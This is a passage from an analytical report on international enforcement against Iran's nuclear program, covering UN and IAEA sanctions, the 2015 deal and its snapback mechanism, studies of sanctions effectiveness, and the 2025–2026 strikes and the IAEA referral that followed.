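The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and electricity generation. It had long hesitated to withdraw this help as a penalty. Findlay attributes this to fear that a penalized state would leave the agency or the NPT, as North Korea had done.

In November 2006 the IAEA's Board refused Iran's request for help with the Arak reactor, which could have produced about nine kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. The Board made wider cuts only after the Security Council ordered them in December. Agency staff then reviewed 55 projects that involved Iran or were open to it. The IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) lists 33 that could continue, 12 that needed case-by-case approval and 10 that had to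 stop. The Agency kept helping Iran with cancer drugs, tests for foot-and-mouth disease and safety at its Bushehr power plant, but stopped helping it plan future power reactors, set up a nuclear technology center and use radiation to treat cables. The Board approved the cuts on 8 March 2007, and Iran said they would not affect enrichment, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007).

Iran was probably right, because the agency had not been helping it enrich uranium. Boureston and Lacey's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* reports that the cuts led Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela to accuse the Board of using assistance as a political tool. Many developing countries had joined the NPT partly for this assistance, and they did not want it to depend on the Board's view of a government.

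### What the Security Council ordered

The Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's program between 2006 and 2010. Their central demand was that Iran suspend enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, which separates plutonium. From December 2006 the Council also demanded that Iran halt heavy-water projects such as Arak.

| Resolution | Vote | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14 to 1 | Gave Iran a month to suspend enrichment and reprocessing |
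| 1737, December 2006 | 15 to 0 | Banned sales of sensitive nuclear and missile technology; froze the assets of 10 organizations and 12 people |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15 to 0 | Banned Iranian arms exports; froze the assets of more people and firms, including a state bank |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14 to 0, 1 abstention | Banned travel by some officials; called for cargo inspections and caution toward Iranian banks |
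| 1835, September 2008 | 15 to 0 | Repeated the demands without new penalties |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12 to 2, 1 abstention | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran and Iranian work on nuclear-capable missiles; created an expert panel |

Kittrie ranked the sanctions of 2006 and 2007 among the weakest the Security Council had ever imposed, and blamed Russian and Chinese interests. Russia was selling Iran weapons and reactors, including a $700 million air defense system. China bought much of its imported oil from Iran, and during the negotiations over resolution 1737 it signed a $16 billion deal to develop an Iranian gas field. Both governments delayed and weakened the sanctions but voted for all six resolutions. Western governments accepted weaker penalties to keep the Council united, which made it harder for Iran to dismiss the demands as American.

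The resolutions also contained many clauses that governments could ignore. States generally regard a clause as binding if the Council "decides" something, but not if it "calls upon" them to act (Mutalov, 2025, *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation*). In 2007 the Council called upon states not to give Iran new loans, and in 2010 it called upon them to block financial services that could help the nuclear program. It never banned the purchase of Iranian oil.

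Russia and China had not agreed to an oil embargo, but the 2010 resolution noted a possible link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work. The United States and the European Union used this sentence to justify imposing stricter sanctions on their own.

### Oil and banking

Iran's economy was vulnerable to sanctions, despite the government's defiance. Kittrie reported that oil exports provided 40 to 50 percent of the government's budget and that Iran imported about 40 percent of its gasoline because it had too few refineries. The United States had almost no trade with Iran left to cut off, so it threatened the foreign companies that did business there. In June 2010 Congress passed penalties for companies that sold gasoline to Iran, and in July the EU restricted trade, finance and energy investment.

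The most damaging law, enacted on 31 December 2011, let the United States exclude foreign banks from the American financial system if they handled transactions with Iran's central bank, which received most of the payments for Iranian oil. Banks had to choose between doing business with Iran and keeping access to dollars, and few could do without dollars. The law exempted banks in countries that significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil, and the United States reviewed these exemptions every six months. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey therefore kept buying Iranian oil, but in smaller amounts. From February 2013, the United States also required buyers to hold their payments in local accounts. Iran could use this money mainly to buy goods from the country where it was held.

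The EU, which had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, banned imports from 1 July 2012, as the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023) records. It also stopped European companies from insuring tankers carrying Iranian oil to any country. These companies insured most of the world's tankers, so the insurance ban also affected Asian buyers. In March 2012 SWIFT, the Belgian company whose network banks use to send payment instructions, disconnected the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list.

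Iranian crude exports fell by more than half in two years. The IMF estimated that the economy shrank by about 6 percent in the year to March 2013 and by almost 2 percent the following year. The rial lost more than half its market value between January 2012 and January 2014, and inflation passed 40 percent. Both the sanctions and the government's poor management of the economy contributed to this. Jack Lew, the US Treasury secretary, estimated in 2015 that the economy was 15 to 20 percent smaller than it would have been had it stayed on its pre-2012 path. Much of the harm fell on ordinary Iranians. Medicine was exempt from sanctions, but hospitals struggled to import it because foreign banks were afraid to process the payments.

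The nuclear program grew throughout. The rounded figures below come from US government and OPEC data on oil and the IAEA's November reports on the program. The uranium column shows the total weight of gas enriched to less than 5 percent that Iran had produced by each date.

| Year | Crude oil exports, barrels a day | Centrifuges installed | Enriched uranium gas produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | More than 2 million | About 330 | Almost none |
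| 2009 | More than 2 million | 8,700 | 1,800 kg |
| 2011 | 2.5 million | 8,000 | 4,900 kg |
| 2013 | 1.1 million | 19,000 | 10,400 kg |

In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Growth in the number of centrifuges stalled between 2009 and 2011. Export bans made special steel and carbon fiber harder to buy, and Stuxnet, a computer virus widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged machines at Natanz. The stall is the best evidence that outside pressure limited Iran's capability, but the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from that of sabotage. The number of centrifuges then more than doubled during the two years when sanctions hurt the economy most.

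The most important change in Iran's conduct may have come before any UN sanctions. In December 2007 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in the fall of 2003. They attributed the halt to international scrutiny and pressure. Iran's secret sites had just become public and American troops had invaded neighboring Iraq, so exposure and fear of attack are more likely causes than UN sanctions.

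### What the 2015 deal required and gave

Iran and six powers (the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany) signed an interim agreement on 24 November 2013. Iran stopped expanding its nuclear program and gave up its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent in exchange for limited sanctions relief. The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it as limits and extensive inspections in exchange for an end to economic sanctions.

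Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, and to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and not enrich at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. It would remove the core of the Arak reactor and rebuild the reactor to produce much less plutonium. It would apply the Additional Protocol again and let inspectors monitor centrifuge production for twenty years and uranium mills for twenty-five. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to a year.

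In return, the Security Council ended its six earlier resolutions, subject to the snapback procedure. It kept restrictions on conventional arms for up to five years and on missiles for up to eight. The EU lifted its oil and banking sanctions. The United States stopped penalizing foreign companies for most business with Iran, but kept its own trade embargo. Iran regained access to more than $100 billion held abroad. The US Treasury thought Iran could freely spend about half of it. Relief began on 16 January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had made the main cuts.

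The Security Council had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment, but the 2015 deal let Iran continue enriching under limits that were to expire. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009. The IAEA's Board then closed the investigation without penalizing Iran.

### Did sanctions produce the deal?

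The timing supports the claim that the oil and banking sanctions led Iran to accept limits. Iran had been under UN sanctions for more than five years without accepting limits when the European oil embargo began, and it signed the interim agreement less than seventeen months later. Its negotiators pressed hardest for relief on oil and banking. Iran would not have dismantled two thirds of its centrifuges to recover that trade if it had valued enrichment more.

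However, the sides were still far apart when they met in Kazakhstan in April 2013, with the oil and banking sanctions in full force. The sanctions alone therefore do not explain the interim agreement reached seven months later. One possible explanation is that the American position also changed. For years the United States had insisted that Iran not enrich uranium at all. In secret talks in Oman in March 2013, American officials told Iran that they would consider a limited enrichment program under strict inspection. William Burns, who led the US team, describes this offer in *The Back Channel* (2019). The interim agreement then referred openly to a future Iranian enrichment program.

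In March 2005, before the sanctions, Iran's negotiators offered the Europeans a program that would start with about 3,000 centrifuges, with limits on enrichment and more inspections. The Europeans refused, partly because the United States would not accept any centrifuges. Ten years later the six powers accepted more centrifuges than Iran had proposed for that first stage. This is strong evidence that sanctions could not make Iran give up enrichment. But the 2005 offer was much vaguer than the final deal and lacked its long-term cap on the uranium stockpile. Sanctions may well explain why Iran accepted tighter limits in 2015 than it had offered in 2005, even though it had much more to dismantle by then.

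Iran's politics also changed when Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated with the Europeans in 2003, won the presidency in June 2013. He called for serious talks three days after taking office, and he and his foreign minister, Javad Zarif, were more willing to compromise than their predecessors. His election was partly connected to the sanctions, though, since he had campaigned on repairing the economy and told voters that centrifuges should spin but so should people's lives. The opening also did not depend on him, because the Oman talks had begun under his predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on nuclear policy throughout, had permitted those talks.

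Finally, Iran had more to trade by 2013. In October 2009 it agreed in principle to exchange 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium, most of its stock, for research reactor fuel, then backed away after opposition at home. By May 2010, when Brazil and Turkey persuaded it to accept a similar swap, the same amount was only about half of its stock, and the United States, France and Russia rejected the arrangement. By 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was threatening to attack if Iran accumulated enough uranium enriched to 20 percent for one bomb. Each new centrifuge let Iran demand more in return for a deal and made the alternative more dangerous for Washington. On this view, both sides built up pressure for years and settled when each had something the other badly wanted.

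The American concession made a deal possible, and the oil and banking sanctions probably made its terms much more favorable to the United States and its partners. The sanctions did not make Iran stop enriching, and the concession alone would have given it little reason to accept twenty-five years of monitoring. Khamenei's reasoning is still largely unknown, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgment.

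### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of sanctions cases is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. Its 2007 edition covers 204 episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the target moved toward the demand, and again for how much sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. Seventy episodes, or 34 percent, were successes. The success rate was 51 percent when the demand was modest and about 30 percent when it was a major change of policy.

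*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), by Robert Pape, rechecked an earlier edition that had counted 40 of its 115 cases as successes. Pape required that the target concede a significant part of the demand after sanctions were threatened or used, and that no more credible explanation exist. Only five of the 40 cases met this test. In 18 of the others, force had decided the outcome, and in eight the target had never conceded. Six were not economic sanctions for political ends, and three were too unclear to judge. Elliott replied that Pape was dismissing sanctions that had worked together with force, although governments often combine the two on purpose.

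Whether sanctions on Iran succeeded depends on the definition of success. Under the Hufbauer method, the case could reasonably score 3 on each scale, which counts as a success, because Iran moved a long way toward the demand and sanctions contributed substantially. It would probably not count as a success under Pape's method, because the American concession is a credible alternative explanation for Iran's movement.

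The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and practitioners, separately assessed three purposes of UN sanctions that older studies had mixed: coercing the target into changing its conduct, constraining what it could do, and signaling support for a norm. It divided 23 UN sanctions programs since 1991 into 63 episodes, and counted an episode as effective if most of the purpose had been achieved and UN sanctions had clearly contributed. The rate of effectiveness was about 10 percent for coercion, and just over a quarter for both constraint and signaling. The UN measures against Iran fit this pattern. They slowed purchases of nuclear parts and gave the United States and Europe a basis for harsher penalties, but did not stop enrichment.

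More recent data do not suggest that governments have become better at using sanctions. The Global Sanctions Data Base, published in 2020, listed 729 cases from 1950 to 2016 and had grown to more than 1,500 by its 2025 release. Its success ratings rely mainly on official statements and press reports, which probably favors governments that want to claim a victory. Even so, the success rate in its first release rose until 1995 and then fell. *How Sanctions Work* (2024), by Narges Bajoghli, Vali Nasr, Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Ali Vaez, argues from interviews and economic data that sanctions on Iran impoverished the middle class and strengthened the security forces. If so, the sanctions weakened the people most likely to want a compromise.

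All these studies count sanctions that governments imposed or, in some cases, openly threatened, so they miss states that never broke the rules because they expected to be punished. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller tried to find these states by comparing countries from 1950 to 2000 and counting a decision not to start a nuclear weapons program as a success. After US laws made sanctions on such programs a credible threat in the late 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security were much less likely to start one. Sanctions rarely stopped programs that were already under way, because governments willing to start one despite the threat had little to lose. Miller also traced how American threats helped end the programs of Taiwan and South Korea, both of which relied on US protection.

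The pattern could partly reflect that protection, since an ally that trusts the United States to defend it needs its own bomb less. After its 1979 revolution, Iran had neither the protection nor much trade with the United States to lose, so Miller would expect American threats not to deter it. But Iran still sold oil to countries whose banks needed dollars, and the United States did not fully use that dependence until 2012, when Iran already had thousands of centrifuges.

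## Iran since 2015, automatic sanctions and military strikes

The 2015 deal ended six UN resolutions on Iran but included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback, that Russia and China could not veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned thirty days later. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and in February 2026 they attacked Iran again. As of December 2026, inspectors still cannot verify what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

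### A veto that restores sanctions

The Security Council wrote snapback into resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. A party that believed another was breaking the deal would first take its complaint to a joint commission of all the parties. The commission had fifteen days to settle it, foreign ministers could take another fifteen, and three advisers could give a non-binding opinion. If the dispute was still unresolved, any party could notify the Council of "significant non-performance".

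The Council had to vote within thirty days of the notice on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, all six earlier resolutions applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

Vetoes usually block penalties, but under this procedure a veto blocked the continuation of sanctions relief. The United States, Britain and France could each give notice and then veto, so any one of them could restore the sanctions. Germany could give notice but had no veto, so it needed another country to veto the relief or at least seven members not to vote for it. By accepting this procedure in 2015, Russia and China gave up their power to use a veto later to protect Iran from these sanctions. In return, the procedure was to expire on 18 October 2025, and restored sanctions would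 not apply retroactively to contracts companies had signed.

Snapback restored all six resolutions or none, so it was useless against a small breach. Iran had also declared in the deal that it would stop complying if sanctions returned, so using the penalty would probably end the agreement. The procedure could also only be used against Iran. Iran was a participant too, but if it complained to the Council about the United States, the only possible result was UN sanctions on Iran, so its real remedy was to stop complying.

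### Goldschmidt's proposal for every violator

Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, proposed that the Security Council adopt a standing resolution under Chapter VII that named no state and set penalties in advance. Any country the IAEA reported in non-compliance would have to accept much wider inspections until the agency was satisfied. If it refused, it would have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing, and other states would stop supplying it with military equipment. Goldschmidt thought governments would agree to such rules more easily before one of their friends was accused.

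The main objection is that this would move the real decision from the Security Council to the IAEA Board, where a simple majority is enough and nobody has a veto. Russia and China have little reason to vote for that. Board members might also become slower to find a breach if they knew penalties would follow automatically. They put off the first finding against Iran for two years when the only consequence they faced triggering was a referral. But the first step in Goldschmidt's scheme is more inspection, which a hesitant member could support more easily than sanctions.

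Snapback bypassed the Board, since one government's belief that Iran was in breach was enough to trigger it. This made it fast once a government used it. But no neutral body had to establish the facts or decide whether that government had the right to complain, and both questions caused trouble later.

### The American withdrawal

On 8 May 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal and ordered US sanctions reimposed. The next day the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, as his inspectors had reported throughout. Trump objected mainly to the terms of the deal, because its limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad.

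The sanctions again threatened foreign companies and banks that did business with Iran. Iranian crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to less than half a million by the end of 2019. European governments opposed the withdrawal and set up a barter company, INSTEX, to let their firms trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

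The US withdrawal removed much of the deterrent in the 2015 deal. The penalty P in the first section's inequality is the violator's loss compared with never having cheated. Once Iran was under sanctions despite complying, it had much less to lose by breaking the deal's limits. It still risked European and UN sanctions, and an attack, which may be why it waited a year and then broke the limits in steps.

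In July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits on the size and enrichment level of its uranium stockpile, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent that April. In a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France's delegate said that Iran had exceeded every limit in the deal by September 2025, and China's delegate answered that American pressure had "left Iran with no choice". Iran called its steps a lawful response to the return of American sanctions.

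### The failed attempt of 2020

In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to extend the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was about to expire under the deal. Only the Dominican Republic supported the American draft. Russia and China voted against it, and the other eleven Security Council members abstained. Six days later, on 20 August, the United States notified the Council of Iran's non-performance.

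The Americans pointed out that resolution 2231 lists the United States among the "participants", and that nobody had amended the list. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the notice, replying that a country that had quit the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's president declined to act on it, and the Council never held the required vote. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back. Secretary-General António Guterres said he could not act while their status was uncertain, so the UN did not revive the sanctions committee or its blacklist. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

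The United States had a respectable argument on a literal reading, but it could not make other governments carry out sanctions they thought it had no right to restore. The procedure let a country restore sanctions without a majority, but only if most governments accepted that the country had used it properly.

### The European notice of August 2025

Britain, France and Germany had opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take their complaint to the Security Council. They wanted to save the deal, and talks on restoring it took up much of 2021 and 2022. Iran had also threatened to leave the NPT if they triggered snapback. By the summer of 2025 they were running out of time to use snapback, which was due to expire on 18 October. They gave notice on 28 August.

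The Europeans offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the agency on 9 September about how inspections might resume, but the Europeans did not think this was enough.

On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favor, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed on 26 September with the same vote count. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* lists the nine opponents as Britain, France, the United States, Denmark, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Somalia. Each draft needed nine votes and got four, so both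 would have failed even without the Western vetoes.

All six resolutions took effect again on 27 September at 8 p.m. in New York, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025). Some accounts give the date as 28 September because it was midnight GMT. The UN again required Iran to suspend all enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water work.

The procedure took thirty days, whereas the Council had taken more than four years after the exposure of Natanz to impose its first sanctions. But by then more than six years had passed since Iran first exceeded the limits. Making the penalty automatic had shortened the last step, and the Europeans still had to choose, as the IAEA Board had after 2003, between a penalty and more time for talks.

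### The Russian, Chinese and Iranian objections

Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never returned. They argue that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and so had no right to complain. Russia's delegate called them "chronic violators". The European governments had failed to deliver the trade that Iran expected, and in October 2023 they kept missile-related sanctions that the deal required them to lift. The three countries also say that the Europeans did not properly complete the dispute procedure before going to the Council.

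They then argue that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and took the whole matter off the Council's agenda. Iran's delegate said that from that date the resolution "ceased to have any legal force or operative effect", according to a United Nations transcript. The Europeans answer that snapback took place first and only the parts of the resolution that had suspended the sanctions expired, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026).

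The argument about expiry depends on the argument about the notice, because the resolution would have ended the Council's role only if nobody had restored the sanctions beforehand. The text favors the Europeans on the notice. As Britain's delegate told the Council, it requires only that a participant give notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance. It does not require the complaining state to have met its own commitments.

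A general legal principle bars a party from claiming rights under an agreement it has repudiated. This principle counted heavily against the United States in 2020, but it is weaker against the Europeans, who had stayed in the deal and tried, without much success, to keep trade going. No court has ruled on any of this. The UN Secretariat, which had refused to act in 2020, accepted the European notice and put the sanctions list back on its website, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Russia called the Secretariat's position "erroneous and unlawful".

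### Sanctions without a working committee

Snapback restored the prohibitions, but staffing and running the bodies that implement them still required agreement among the Council's members. The sanctions committee, named after resolution 1737, decides by consensus. In the first nine months after snapback, it had no chair and held no meetings. Russia and China blocked an American proposal to update the blacklist, the appointment of eight experts the Secretariat had proposed for the monitoring panel, and the committee's own reports. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) described the same paralysis in September.

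The Security Council could hold meetings about the committee more easily, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Eleven members outvoted Russia and China to hold them in March and June 2026, but could not save the panel of experts in September.

| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions return |
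| 26 September 2025 | Extend resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions return |
| 12 March 2026 | Discuss the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 9 June 2026 | Discuss the sanctions committee | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The panel had never started work, because the Council could not agree on its members (Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Its mandate had to be renewed each year by an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto. Russia had ended the panel on North Korea the same way in 2024. Designers of future snapback clauses would do well to make the monitors as hard to remove as the sanctions.

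In June Liberia's delegate proposed that the UN Secretariat take over reporting temporarily. After the September veto, the US delegation said it would stop trying to set up the panel and focus on appointing a committee chair and updating the blacklist, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by October Washington was also promoting a separate multilateral body to monitor the sanctions.

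The dispute has also disrupted Council work unrelated to Iran. Russia and China blocked the Council's whole program of work in March and again in June to keep the committee's briefings off the schedule. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) also attributes the deadlock over committee chairs to the dispute.

### Who applies the sanctions

The European Union restored its own oil embargo and banking sanctions on 29 September 2025, and Japan and Turkey froze the assets of listed Iranian companies and individuals within days. The sanctions committee received 13 requests to exempt money from the asset freeze between September 2025 and June 2026. At least some governments were therefore applying the freeze, since a government that ignored it would not need an exemption. Russia and China replied to each request that they did not consider themselves bound.

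The restored resolutions do not ban purchases of Iranian oil. China, by far the largest buyer, bought about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025, according to ship-tracking data. That was more than Iran had sold to all its customers together in 2013, when American and European sanctions were hurting it most. Small Chinese refineries bought much of the oil at a discount. They did little business in dollars, so they had less to fear from exclusion from the American banking system than the large banks and refiners Washington had threatened in 2012. European companies had already left Iran in 2018, so the EU's embargo reduced Iran's trade little further.

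The arms trade is a better test of the UN sanctions, because the resolutions do ban most of it. According to an editorial by VOA, the US government broadcaster, American officials say Russia has repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. If so, Russia, one of the five countries with a veto, is both breaking the sanctions and blocking the panel that would have reported it. Without the panel, other governments have to rely mainly on American and European intelligence, which the accused can dismiss as partisan.

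The heaviest pressure on Iran's trade since the spring of 2026 has come from the US Navy, which has blockaded Iranian ports during the war. The UN Charter treats a blockade as a use of force under Article 42, not as a sanction under Article 41, and the Security Council has not authorized this one. Associated Press (2026) reported that the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in one week in September. Oil figures for 2026 are therefore almost useless for judging whether the UN sanctions work.

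### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time since 2005. Its resolution, IAEA (2025), concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Some later accounts date the finding to June 2026, but the Board only restated it then.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day. On 22 June, American aircraft dropped 30,000-pound bombs on the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz. A ceasefire began on 24 June. Iran's government reported more than a thousand deaths, and Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel.

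The Board's finding did not authorize or recommend an attack. Israel had been preparing the operation for months, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he ordered the preparations in November 2024. At most, the vote gave Israel some political cover. But some Board members had resisted a referral in 2003 because they feared it would help justify an American attack, and the timing of the 2025 attack will make that fear harder to dismiss. Governments that oppose a war may be slower to vote for the next finding.

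Estimates of the damage varied widely. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor at the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been working (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By this measure, twelve days of bombing limited Iran's capability more than years of UN sanctions had.

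The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before the strikes. About 265 kilograms of that is uranium-235, and the agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply about ten if Iran enriched it further. Most of the enrichment work is already done, so a plant much smaller than Natanz could finish it. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of this uranium remain at one site, but the agency cannot check.

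Before the strikes, inspectors regularly visited the declared enrichment plants, even though Iran had restricted their other work. They have not entered the bombed plants since. Agency guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors have also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran announced in June 2025. They were due to visit it on the day Israel attacked, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

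Iran therefore has fewer centrifuges than before the strikes, but other governments know much less about its most dangerous nuclear material. Which of these changes matters more depends on whether Iran is trying to build a bomb, and nobody can establish that without inspections. The strikes also gave Iran a stronger reason to want one.

### Inspections under the threat of attack

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the June strikes, then allowed some visits to undamaged sites. In November 2025 the IAEA Board called on Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the September agreement on resuming inspections (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

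A year later Iran told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening more attacks on its nuclear sites. Its ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible for the loss of monitoring was blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and asked for assurances that the agency would keep its findings confidential.

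Western governments answer, correctly, that a state cannot legally suspend its safeguards agreement, and they add that the IAEA sees no technical reason for its inspectors to stay away. But Iran has a practical reason to worry, since an attacker could use an inspector's report on where the uranium is to choose targets. Iran could reduce the risk by letting inspectors confirm the quantity of uranium before arguing about access to every building, and the IAEA has suggested such gradual steps. Iran also gains from uncertainty about the uranium, because a hidden stockpile is one of the few things it has left to bargain with.

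### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and struck command posts, air defenses, missile sites and airfields. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that they also hit nuclear facilities. Iran fired on neighboring Gulf states and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil.

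The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April, and Trump later extended it indefinitely. The two sides came close to agreeing on a memorandum that would have ended the war and opened talks on nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief. They had not finished it by June, and in September they were exchanging strikes again.

Calling the whole war enforcement would be a stretch. One of its purposes was to prevent an Iranian bomb, but killing a country's leader and attacking its armed forces go far beyond responding to a safeguards breach. The war has not brought compliance either. Nine months after it began, Iran was giving inspectors less access than in the months before it, and it was impossible to verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, as the Council demanded.

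### Were the attacks legal?

The Security Council authorized neither attack, so their legality depends on whether they were self-defense. In June 2025 Israel argued that Iran was close to a weapon that would threaten Israel's existence. The United States told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defense with Israel. Some lawyers add that Israel and Iran had been in an armed conflict since exchanging missile strikes in 2024, and that Israel therefore did not need a new Iranian attack to justify its own.

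Most international lawyers who wrote about the 2025 strikes rejected these claims, and Davenport and Rostampour, writing for the Arms Control Association, call the strikes "illegal". American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, which makes it hard to argue that a nuclear attack was imminent. Israel has a stronger case than the United States for saying the strikes were part of an existing conflict, but it would still have to justify bombing nuclear plants months after the last exchange of fire.

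The Security Council did not penalize the attackers, and an American veto would have blocked any penalty. But in March 2026 the Council condemned Iran's strikes on its neighbors by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. A Russian draft that called on all sides to stop fighting received only four votes.

### The referral of September 2026

By then the Board had still not reported its June 2025 finding to the Security Council, although the IAEA Statute requires it to. The Board put off the report when it made the finding, to give Iran time, and put it off again in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, lists these delays and concludes that patience had not improved Iran's cooperation. The Board passed its June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's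 *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board was still only "ready" to consider the timing of a report.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to send the Council its resolutions and the director general's latest report. The Board also demanded that Iran urgently remedy its non-compliance, while supporting a diplomatic settlement. The referral came almost fifteen months after the finding, compared with just over four months in 2005 and 2006.

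The referral imposed no new sanctions. According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said there was nothing to refer "because Iran has not been in non-compliance", and blamed the attacks for what the Board called violations. The attacks may explain the loss of access after June 2025, but not the uranium traces, which Iran had already left unexplained for six years when the attacks began.

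The vote may have given the Council a legal reason to discuss Iran that did not depend on snapback, so even a government that thought resolution 2231 had expired had a new report to consider. Russia still disputed the legality of the Council's 27 October meeting, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, and no new penalty has followed.

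Diplomacy has made little further progress. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, held indirect talks with the American envoy Steve Witkoff in New York on 21 September. Three days later President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a wider agreement. At the Board's meeting in November, Grossi reported that inspectors had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The Council's next briefing on Iran, on 7 December, will cover a new report by the secretary-general on resolution 2231, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Russia, China and Iran say the secretary-general no longer has a mandate to write one.

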